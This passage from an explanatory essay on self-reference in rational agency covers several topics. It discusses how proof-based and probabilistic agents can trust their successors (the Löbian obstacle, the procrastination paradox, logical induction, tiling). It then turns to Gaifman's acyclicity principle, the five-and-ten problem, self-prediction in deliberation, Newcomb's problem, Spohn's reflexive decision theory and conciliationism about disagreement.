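Suppose Ana and Ben now take only actions that T proves will keep the town dry for κ days, and Ben can always find such an action. Ana will run the dam safely today and hand over to Ben tonight. If κ is greater than 0, the rule lets Ana conclude from Ben's proof of κ dry days that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days after the handover. Adding today gives κ dry days. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So Ana can prove in T that the handover will keep the town dry for κ days. Ben can use the same argument for his successor, and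 the handovers can continue indefinitely.

However, Ana cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If she could, she could apply the rule to "0 = 1" and prove that T is consistent, which would mean T is inconsistent. So her trust in Ben lets her prove that the town will stay dry for κ days, but not that it will stay dry for even one. We can conclude more because we know that T is right for every value of κ, but she cannot use this in her own proofs.

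### Trusting stronger theories about some things

The theories can also keep changing from one agent to the next forever, if each agent trusts the next only about some statements. Fallenstein and Soares report a 2013 result by Fallenstein that gives an infinite sequence of *sound* theories (theories that prove only true statements). Each theory Tₙ in the sequence proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about every claim of the form "for all t, C(t) holds", where a computer can check C(t) for each t. For example, C(t) could be "the town stays dry up to day t" in a world that a computer could simulate.

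Such claims are special because a consistent theory cannot prove a false one. Suppose a theory proved that the town never floods, but the town flooded on day 40. The theory could also prove that the flood happened, by simulating the first 40 days, so it would be inconsistent. Tₙ therefore only has to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

One way to arrange this is to count down from a number that probably doesn't exist. Let k be the position, in a list of all ZFC proofs, of the first proof that ends in a contradiction, if there is one. Consider a ladder of theories that starts with PA, where each rung adds the axiom that the rung below is consistent. Let Tₙ be PA with the axiom that if k exists, rung k − n is consistent. For any given n, PA can prove that if k exists, it is larger than n, so rung k − n exists too.

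We can now prove in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If k doesn't exist, ZFC is consistent, and so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁. If k exists, adding this fact to Tₙ₊₁ gives rung k − n, which is consistent by the axiom of Tₙ. Nearly everyone believes that ZFC is consistent, so the countdown should never begin.

Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons between total rewards can have the required form if rewards further in the future count for less. But some important claims do not have it, including "somebody will eventually press the button".

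### The procrastination paradox

In the *procrastination paradox*, Ana, Ben, Cleo and infinitely many others take turns spending a day in a room with a button. They all want somebody to press it but don't care when. Ana thinks, "If I leave it, Ben will either press it or have a proof that somebody after him will. Either way, somebody will press it, so I can leave it." Ben thinks the same about Cleo, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button.

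If everyone uses the same theory and it proves its own soundness, the theory is inconsistent, so a bad decision is no surprise. The paradox also arises for a sequence of different theories. Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences in which each theory extends PA and proves that the next one is sound. In the button story, each theory would then prove that somebody will press the button on a later day, although nobody does.

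Such theories may still be consistent, but they have only *nonstandard models*, interpretations that contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. In these models somebody does press the button, but on a day whose number is one of the extra ones. Fallenstein's sequence avoids this result because each of its theories trusts the next only about a limited class of claims.

| Theories the agents use | Can an agent justify waiting? | Who presses the button? |
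|---|---|---|
| one theory that proves its own soundness | yes | nobody |
| an infinite sequence, each proving the next sound | yes | nobody |
| T₇, T₆, and so on down to T₀ | yes, until T₀ | the eighth agent |
| ZFC for everyone | no | the first agent |
| one theory with a parameter κ | no | the first agent |
| Fallenstein's sequence | not by this argument | somebody |

In the fifth row, each agent wants a press today or within the next κ days. What T proves must hold even when κ is 0, so T cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. In the last row, if nobody pressed the button, every agent would have had a proof that somebody later would, and sound theories don't prove false statements. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the agents who use ZFC avoid the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. They press the button because they cannot justify leaving it to others. A solution to the obstacle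 therefore must not bring the paradox back.

In the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations are unlikely and many ways of reasoning fail in them. The story does depend on unusual preferences, since Ana would press the button at once if she valued a press tomorrow even 1% less than a press today. But the theory would still prove its false theorem about anyone who keeps waiting, and an agent who uses the theory may make other bad decisions.

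### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a theory can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language that can describe those probabilities. They developed the idea at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth.

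Whenever the theory assigns a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does so. We can test this rule on G, a relative of the liar sentence that reads "The probability of G is below 1/2."

Only a probability of exactly 1/2 is consistent for G, as with the machine that did the opposite of what its oracle answered. If G's probability were lower, for example, the theory would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is below 1/2, which is G itself, so G would have probability 1. If G's probability is exactly 1/2, the theory assigns probability 1 to its lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and within every narrower interval around 1/2. But the theory can still assign probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2, as consistency requires.

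If the rule also covered exact values, the theory would be certain that the probability was exactly 1/2 and therefore that G was false, and the contradiction would return. Christiano and his co-authors avoid this by letting the theory be wrong about its own probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount. Similarly, a reflective oracle may give either answer when a probability is exactly at the threshold.

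Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as systems based on proof. A theory of this kind can consistently give probability 1 to somebody eventually pressing the button and probability 0 to a press on each particular day. Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could carry out the system's calculations.

### Logical induction

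In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the *logical inductor*, a method that a computer can, in principle, use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them every day. The probabilities can be treated as prices for shares that are worth $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. By definition, no efficient trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits by betting against the inductor's prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

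For G, the traders keep the price near 50 cents. Suppose each day has its own version of G, which says that its price that day is below 50 cents. If the price were often 45 cents, those versions would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares worth $1 for 45 cents. If the price were often 55 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The inductor can find suitable prices because each trader's orders have to change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

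The inductor only has to withstand traders that run much faster than it does. It has to keep track of more and more of them, so it runs too slowly to count as an efficient trader itself. This is a level restriction based on computing time, like Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven. A trader with far more time than the inductor could finish hard calculations first and win money from it forever.

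Although the inductor is not one of these traders, it can learn to trust its later prices. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that tomorrow's price for a statement will be 90 cents, and a 70% chance that it will be 20 cents. Today's price should then be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 cents. If prices were regularly lower than the average calculated this way, a trader could buy each day and sell the next day at a profit. The trader doesn't have to compute tomorrow's prices, because it can wait for them.

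If the inductor learns only that its later price for a statement will be above 90 cents, it should now give the statement a probability of about 90% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in the inductor's own reasoning. Line 2 of Ana's argument was that whatever T proves is true, while the inductor's version is only that its later probabilities are about as reliable as their values imply. Even this holds only in the long run, and the general theory doesn't give the number of days it will take.

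An agent could also use arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses hypothetical algorithms that estimate a quantity from such arguments and revise the estimate when they receive new ones. Such an algorithm would trust itself if it raised its estimate upon learning that a good argument for a large value exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody had yet worked out in detail how such an algorithm would operate.

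### Trust as not wanting to change the other agent

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it never wants its later self to lose it. The definition of trust can also apply between people and AI systems, in either direction.

They study agents who follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends doing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. In the first version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, and this can give it a reason to distrust itself. Suppose Ana has to press a red or green button twice, and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If she thinks her other choice is red with probability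 r, pressing red has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − r) dollars. She therefore presses red if r is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice would pay more, so an agent like her would have a reason to rewrite itself.

The second version chooses a plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using it never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as only its outward behaviour affects the results. This is because for any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without one. But they find the theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

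Demski and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for the first version, in which the agent knows only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will choose. One assumption rules out the coordination problem with the buttons. Another limits a self-modification to changing the agent's response to one situation. The agent must also be able to tell how valuable its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

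An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this last assumption with learning. It first shows that if an agent misjudges the value of a later choice, a self-modification can look better by at most the size of that error. An agent with an error of 0.1 and no other reason to modify itself would prefer doing so by at most 0.1. Under further conditions, the average preference for self-modification falls to zero as the agent learns. But the average can fall to zero even if the agent wants to rewrite itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the result doesn't rule out an irreversible rewrite on one of those days.

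### Which aims are still unmet?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to be able to build a very similar successor with the same goals, which could build another, and so on without limit. Fallenstein and Soares concluded in 2014 that no fully satisfying solution existed. Later work on logical induction showed how a reasoner with limited computing time can trust its own future probabilities, but this trust is not enough for a decision rule.

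According to Demski and colleagues, a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so an updateless agent should not simply do what it would have committed to at the start. The inductor also covers only finitely many statements on any day, and a full description of its later beliefs is too long to be one of them. They suggest conditions that might overcome these problems but don't prove that the conditions are enough. The follow-up leaves open what happens if the successor has its own logical inductor, whose prices may differ from the first agent's. Ana and Ben are in this situation, as is any AI system that designs a new one instead of adjusting itself.

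Some critics doubt that the problem is worth solving in this form. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls logical certainty an illusion, since even an agent that relies on proofs has to assume probabilities for the environments it could be in. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think it is a natural one for reasoning about code. They also expect similar problems to arise for agents that don't rely on proofs, and the probabilistic system that procrastinates supports this view.

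A reader's comment on the research proposal *seeking collaborators* suggests keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes more powerful. *Paradoxes of rational agency* makes a related proposal, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its code. Ana would use Ben only as an adviser, so she would not have to approve his actions in advance, but she could never retire from running the gates.

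## Can a rule for all rational agents guide a choice that pays for irrationality?

Ana could not approve in advance the decisions Ben would reach with her own theory. A rule of rational choice can cause a similar difficulty within a single decision. The rule "Never pick an option if you believe another one is better" applies to all rational agents, so it also applies to the choice an agent is using it to make. This is harmless as long as the value of the options doesn't depend on whether the choice is rational.

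### A bonus for acting irrationally

In a puzzle by Gaifman, Mr. Z. offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take the left box or both. Before Adam decides, Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam is sure that Mr. Z. keeps his promises and can tell whether a choice is rational.

Gaifman counts a choice as rational if the agent believes that no other option is better, and as irrational if the agent believes that another option is better. Without the promise of a bonus for irrationality, taking only one box would be irrational, so Adam might do that to win the bonus. But if he expects to win the bonus by taking only one box, that choice is no longer irrational.

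| What Adam does to win the bonus | What he expects to get | What he expects from the other option | Is his choice rational? | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | $110 | $20 | yes | $10 |
| takes both boxes | $120 | $10 | yes | $20 |

Either way, he loses the bonus because he expected to win it. He may conclude that he can't win it, forget about the promise and take both boxes for $20. But then he believes that taking one box is worse, so doing that would be irrational and would seem to win the bonus after all. The strengthened liar paradox arises again in the same way after we say that its sentence is neither true nor false. Tossing a coin doesn't help either. The toss is worth $15 on average, and once Adam sees that it can't win the bonus, he again prefers to take both boxes.

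Gaifman avoids the loop by denying that Adam can use the promise in his reasoning. Adam may believe that one box is worse than two, but he may not infer that taking one would win the bonus. He should therefore take both and accept $20. Some people told Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, because Adam does best exactly if he doesn't do best. He replied that this would follow only if the promise gave a rational agent some way to get the $100, which it doesn't.

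The comparison with the liar is inexact, because the liar sentence has no truth value for anyone, whereas an observer can check whether Adam acted irrationally once he has chosen. If he took one box on a whim while believing that two were better, he would get the bonus. The promise is therefore true or false for observers, but Adam can't use it while he is deliberating. Moore's sentence about the rain is similar, since anyone except the speaker can coherently assert it of him.

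In a second puzzle, Mr. Z. promises Adam $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. But suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. If Adam expects the bonus only for hiring the locksmith, he compares $109 for hiring him with $10 for taking only the open box, so hiring is rational by his own beliefs. If he expects it only for taking the open box, he compares $9 with $110, so taking that box is rational. Either expectation confirms itself, just as "This sentence is true" can consistently be considered true or false. Gaifman again leaves the bonus out of the deliberation, so Adam compares $9 with $10 and shouldn't hire the locksmith.

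### Cassandra's forecast

The same kind of loop can arise from ordinary advice. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 for a couple of weeks and offers her $500 in interest. She is inclined to agree. Then she meets Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably break his promise, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

Eve averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's, and the weight she gives Cassandra depends on Cassandra's record. Refusing the loan is worth 0 to her. Gaifman gives these numbers for lending, and we can calculate the last column from them.

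| | Repaid with interest | Repaid without interest | Not repaid | Expected value of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Eve | 13 | 7 | −16 | |
| Eve's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Cassandra's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
| Average, with weight 0.8 for Cassandra | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Average, with weight 0.7 for Cassandra | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Eve starts by giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8, so she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's forecast about her is wrong. That lowers Cassandra's weight to, say, 0.7, and then Eve should lend. If she lends, the forecast is right and the weight rises above 0.8, so she should refuse.

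The loop doesn't depend on this way of averaging. Suppose Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise does what she feels like doing, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve takes her advice, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, and she no longer counts as an expert. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, and Eve's rule says she should have taken the advice.

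Gaifman thinks Eve can't let Cassandra's reliability guide her choice while also treating that choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability. Eve should therefore leave the forecast about herself out of her deliberation. The weight then stays at 0.8, and she refuses.

Gaifman's Jonah, an adviser who correctly predicts that people will follow his advice, creates the opposite problem. If Jonah starts with a weight of about 0.73, where lending and refusing are nearly equal, following his advice makes it look right and ignoring it makes it look wrong. Eve would then have a reason to take the advice just because she was going to take it.

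### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman rules out both kinds of loop with the *acyclicity principle*. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to that option and to the alternatives, but may not refer essentially to the act of choosing. Adam may say "I take both boxes because $20 is more than $10," but he may not add "but choosing both for that reason is rational, so choosing one would have won the bonus." The principle resembles Russell's vicious-circle principle, and Gaifman defends it similarly, as a condition for coherent reasoning that holds independently of the paradoxes that revealed it.

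He makes an exception for *signalling*, where the choice matters because of what someone else will think of it. For example, a man meets a friend at the airport, though she could easily get into town alone, so that she will know he chose to come. His reason refers to his choice, but only as something she will have a belief about. The exception would also cover Adam if he had secretly learned of the bonus and a less perceptive Mr. Z. didn't know this. Adam could then take one box to look irrational and collect $110.

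The principle allows agents to refer to other people's choices and their own past and future ones. If Clive asks again the next day, Eve may therefore count the failed forecast, lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7 and lend him the money. This is consistent but a little uncomfortable, because nothing about Clive has changed overnight. Eve could have foreseen on the first day that refusing would give her this evidence, but the principle did not allow her to use it then.

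Gaifman also applies the principle to Hofstadter's argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument, "We are both rational, so we will choose alike, so I should cooperate," refers to the speaker's own choosing. If the speaker reasons one step further, the argument defeats itself, because defecting is better if the other player is going to cooperate for this reason.

Even identical twins need not make correlated choices. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often in the long run, but neither result helps us predict the other. To favour cooperation, Ana needed a chance above 3/4 that Ben would match her choice. For twins, this requires a correlation above 1/2 between their choices, which similarity alone doesn't provide.

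### No probabilities for one's present options

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already argued that people should not predict their own choices while deliberating. Levi held that deliberation ends once people know what they will choose, and that an option they have ruled out is no longer an option. Spohn objected even to intermediate probabilities, such as a 70% chance of choosing the red wine.

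Gaifman derives both views from the acyclicity principle. If one of my reasons were an estimate of how likely I am to choose the red wine, that reason would refer to my choosing, which the principle forbids.

An agent can also be committed indirectly to a probability for her own choice. Suppose Eve thinks the probability that Cassandra is reliable is 0.6, and that it would rise to 0.9 if Eve lent the money and fall to 0.1 if Eve refused. The laws of probability then require her to give lending a probability of (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625, even if she never asked herself how likely it was. Gaifman therefore requires agents to treat their choice as statistically independent of anything they think it doesn't affect. Eve's choice may reveal something about Cassandra's reliability but doesn't change it, so when she deliberates, she must keep the probability at 0.6 for both options.

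Some apparent self-predictions are harmless. If a friend who calculates faster than I do tells me which option I will find best, I can rely on her answer, because I had already decided to take whichever option the calculation favours. If I toss a coin to decide, I can give each result a probability of 1/2, because I have already chosen to toss it and am only carrying out that choice.

### Agents that choose by proof

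A program that bases its choices on proofs can run into a similar loop. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It takes the ten unless it finds a proof in PA of the following statement.

*If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.*

The program seems certain to take the ten, since PA can easily prove that the ten is worth $10. But it takes the five:

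1. Suppose the statement has a proof. Then the program takes the five and gets $5, so the first half is true.
2. The program doesn't take the ten, so the second half has a false first part and is also true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement.

The program finds the proof and takes the five, which makes the statement true, so PA hasn't proved anything false. But the program has treated the fact that it won't take the ten as if it were information about what the ten is worth.

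The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*. Before considering payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it won't take the five and a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds either, it immediately takes the note it has just proved it won't take. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so no such proof exists if PA proves only true statements.

This also removes the bad proof. PA proves that the ten is worth $10, so a proof that taking it pays $0 would give a proof that the program doesn't take it. By the chicken rule, the program would then take it, contradicting that proof. So there is no proof that taking the ten pays $0, and the program takes the ten. The three-step argument fails at the first step because PA can't prove that the chicken rule won't apply, so it doesn't follow in PA that the program takes the five.

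A real program would have to limit both searches, and the limit for the chicken rule would have to be slightly higher, because it takes a few extra lines to get from the bad statement to "I won't take the ten." Someone with a longer search can still prove what the program will do, just as observers can judge Mr. Z.'s promise when Adam can't use it. The chicken rule only prevents a program from being certain about its own actions. The program can still give them probabilities between 0 and 1, so the rule corresponds to Levi's claim about knowledge, not Spohn's stronger one.

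### Betting on one's own choice

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz examines the arguments for the stronger claim, including one by Spohn about bets. Suppose Ana prefers red wine to white by 4 units, and somebody offers her a bet that she will drink white. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by taking it and drinking white, which is more than the 4 she loses by not drinking red. If it costs 4 and pays 6, she gains only 2 and should decline. In both bets the price is two thirds of the prize, so a fixed probability of drinking white would make both attractive or neither. Spohn concluded that she has no such probability.

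Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes Ana is certain to drink white once she has taken the first bet. It therefore relies on the kind of self-prediction that Levi and Spohn reject. He also thinks bets are a poor way to measure the probability of an event when the offer of a bet changes that probability. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

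For cases like this, Rabinowicz suggests a different test, in which Ana agrees to a price for a bet before she learns whether she will buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she drinks red, and her probability of drinking red is 0.6. At a price of 5 she would expect to lose 1 if she had to sell, and at a price of 7 she would expect to lose 1 if she had to buy. If she judges the agreement by the worse case, she accepts only a price of 6, which reveals her probability. As long as she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine.

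Levi combines the bet and the choice into one decision. If Ana prefers red, she can bet on red and then drink it, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize for the bet. If her betting odds reflect her probabilities, she is then certain that she will drink red. White is no longer a real possibility for her, so a rule requiring her to prefer red excludes nothing. Hájek objects that rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may have to work out which choice is rational.

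In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers Rabinowicz with the more limited claim that people can assign probabilities to their present options without contradicting themselves, but that these probabilities are useless for deliberation.

### The case for predicting oneself

Rabinowicz thinks these probabilities are useful. Someone who finds an option unattractive and thinks she is unlikely to choose it can spend less time considering it. He adds that even if the probabilities were useless, an agent would need a reason to give them up. Ana may have had good evidence before deliberating that she would probably drink red, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence.

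Hájek makes this a general objection. On the standard Bayesian view, people should revise their probabilities in response to evidence, but Levi and Spohn require people's probabilities for their own options to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Their ban also extends to other events. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a probability for going to Iraq, he may not have one for her worrying either.

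Defenders of the ban sometimes say that deliberating agents have no evidence about what they will choose. Hájek answers that agents usually have more evidence than anyone else, because they know their past choices and can notice which way they are leaning. It would be odd if everyone else at the table could estimate whether Ana will drink red but she could not. Hájek follows the philosopher James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that an agent's own will provides evidence that overrides the evidence outsiders have.

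The complaint that the ban excludes useful self-knowledge is strongest when the value of an option depends on how likely the agent is to choose it. In a well-known example, a man in Damascus can stay or go to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where it predicted he would be. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, which is a reason to stay. Let p be his probability of going to Aleppo, and suppose he gives the same probability to Death being there. If he treats Death's location as fixed, his chance of survival is 1 − p in Aleppo and p in Damascus. These are equal only when p is 1/2. He can't make this calculation without a probability for his own choice.

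The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation on calculations like this. As Hájek describes it, agents start with probabilities for their options and use them to work out what each option is worth. They then raise the probabilities of the better options and repeat the process until the probabilities stop changing. On this account, deliberation largely consists of making the estimates that Levi and Spohn ban. Skyrms also uses the theory to derive several kinds of game-theoretic equilibrium from the principle of maximising expected value.

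Gaifman would not object if the man in Damascus merely had a probability for going to Aleppo, since he says such probabilities are harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents may use them as reasons. Cassandra's case gives a good argument against this, because reasoning from the estimate only takes Eve back to where she started. In Damascus, the same kind of reasoning has a stable point, but the man can't find it if he is banned from using the probability as a reason.

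In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. In her view, all agents face a real puzzle over how to take account of evidence about what they are likely to do.

The ban still permits much practical self-knowledge, because Levi allows agents to predict their future choices. A former smoker at a party can refuse a cigarette because he expects that smoking it would lead him to smoke many more, but not because he expects to refuse it.

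### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, Eve sees $1,000 in a transparent box. A second, opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both.

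If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way Eve gets $1,000 more by taking both. A friend who could see into that box would want her to take both, whatever was in it.

Gaifman thinks the problem doesn't depend on a predictor, though the predictor makes it look like another case of Cassandra, since a forecast of Eve's choice serves as a reason for the choice. Eve would still face the problem if she knew nothing about a predictor but had seen a great many rounds of the game, in which people who took one box nearly always found it full and people who took both nearly always found that box empty.

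Gaifman's acyclicity principle doesn't by itself determine whether Eve should take one box or both, because she first has to decide what her choice has a bearing on. If she thinks it has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, she must treat her choice and the contents as independent. The argument for taking one box then violates the principle, and she should take both. But Gaifman doubts that she can still think this after seeing so many rounds. She is able to take one box, and people who do so get rich. He concludes that the contents of the box are not simply given, even though they lie in the past, and that she should take one.

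David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes, said it was not his fault that the game rewards irrationality. Gaifman finds this unconvincing. Intelligent players could do nothing about a game that punished intelligence, but anyone can take one box in this game. He compares Lewis to someone who has seen a coin land tails 90 times out of 100, keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical, and blames nature for his losses. A defender of Lewis could answer that the gambler is wrong about the coin, whereas players who take both boxes needn't be wrong about anything. They can expect to find the opaque box empty and still correctly believe that leaving the $1,000 behind would not have filled it.

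### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Spohn recommended taking both boxes from 1976 on but later changed his mind, though he still held that the choice can't affect the past. His new theory began with a broader idea of planning. In *Strategic Rationality*, he argues that a plan should make future actions depend on the agent's future beliefs and desires, not just on external events. Agents therefore have to judge which possible future states of mind would put them in a better position to decide. They should seek education, which leads to a better state, and guard against brainwashing, which leads to a worse one.

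In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers Ben $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would make him ill for a few hours. He gets the money even if he doesn't drink it. By noon he will have no reason to drink it, and since he knows this in advance, it seems that he can't sincerely intend to.

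An ordinary model of this decision includes Ben's possible actions and their effects, but not his deciding. In this model, drinking has no effect on the scan, so he shouldn't drink. Spohn adds the decision itself, including the beliefs and desires behind it, as a separate item with its own effects, and calls the result a *reflexive* model. If Ben decides before midnight, his decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. His choice is then between $10,000 with a few hours of illness and nothing, so he should decide to drink and, at noon, do so without reconsidering.

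Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If Eve's decision influences both the prediction and what she does, she should decide to take one box. In an earlier model by Ellery Eells, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and Eve's decision. Since Eve knows her own state of mind when she acts, she learns nothing more about that factor from her action, so she should instead take both boxes.

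If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person should avoid having it, and so should not smoke.

The reflexive model seems to break the rule against assigning probabilities to one's own actions, since Ben knows what he has decided and can predict that he will drink. Spohn keeps the rule by deriving a simpler model from the reflexive one, removing the present decision and all probabilities for the actions it settles. Because the decision was a common cause of the drinking and the scan, the simpler model keeps a link from the drinking to the scan, even though the drinking comes later. This link represents the missing common cause, not backward causation. The simpler model contains everything Ben needs to find the best action. The reflexive model adds only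 his knowledge of his own state of mind and whatever follows from it, which makes no difference to what he should do. Spohn admits that nobody yet knows the right general rule for models with several decisions, but these two puzzles involve only one.

Spohn's solution requires the decision to come early enough. In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but Eve may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to beliefs that people hold without having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem. If Eve makes up her mind only after the prediction, her decision can't have influenced it, and by the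 same theory she should take both boxes.

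## Can a standard for judging all agents be applied to the agent who uses it?

Philosophers who recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem concede that people who take one box usually leave richer. Whether this counts against their advice depends on how we should judge rules of choice. But anyone who judges such rules also follows one, so the standard they use must also apply to their own rule. The same problem arises for rules of belief, and philosophers have studied it most closely in a rule about disagreement.

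### When equals disagree

Suppose Ana is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, while Ben is 30% sure. They have the same evidence and equally good records as forecasters, which makes them *epistemic peers*. According to *conciliationism*, Ana should move at least a little towards Ben's view, because she has no special reason to think the mistake is his. In a simple version of the rule, peers meet halfway, so Ana should become 60% sure.

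People disagree about conciliationism too. Ana's friend Cleo, whom she considers a peer in philosophy, thinks people should never change their minds because somebody disagrees. If Ana's rule applies to every subject, she has to move towards Cleo's view and so away from the rule. Philosophers who are peers do disagree about whether the rule is true, and Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, describes the objection that the rule therefore defeats itself.

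In a chapter of *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010), the philosopher Adam Elga considers two arguments against conciliationism. He rejects the first, which is that Ana will end up conceding everything to anyone stubborn. According to this argument, if Ben stays at 30%, Ana moves to 60%, then to 45%, then to 37.5%, and so on. Elga replies that Ana knew after the first round that Ben wouldn't move, so she learns nothing new from his later refusals and can stay at 60%.

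He accepts the second argument, that conciliationism gives incoherent advice when applied to itself. Suppose Ana talks to Cleo before she talks to Ben. She meets Cleo halfway, and now gives equal weight to meeting people halfway and to standing firm. When Ben disagrees about the rain, meeting him halfway leads to 60% and standing firm leads to 90%, so she might settle on 75%. Her original rule of meeting people halfway therefore requires 60% when applied directly to her disagreement with Ben, but 75% when applied first to her disagreement with Cleo.

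### A magazine that rates magazines

Elga illustrates the problem with the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which he imagines rating other consumer magazines as well as appliances. Suppose it tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which recommends only toaster Y. Readers can't do both. To be consistent, *Consumer Reports* must not rate another magazine above itself if their recommendations conflict.

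He argues that the same is true of any *fundamental* method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates. Such a method specifies how to respond to every possible course of experience. If it recommended switching to a method with different responses, it would recommend two incompatible responses to some experience. It must therefore be dogmatic about its own correctness.

Elga concludes that people should be conciliatory about most things, but not about disagreement itself. He denies that this self-exemption is arbitrary and argues by analogy. A reader might complain that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first for twenty-eight years in a row, although it is impartial about toasters and cars. The editors could reply that they can't recommend one toaster as the best while also recommending a magazine that ranks a different one first.

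### Lewis's immodest methods

David Lewis had used the comparison with consumer magazines in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He asked how someone could choose an *inductive method*, a systematic way of basing degrees of belief on evidence. To choose the most accurate one, we have to estimate how accurate each method is, and we need an inductive method to do that. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, when we use it to make these estimates, no rival comes out as more accurate.

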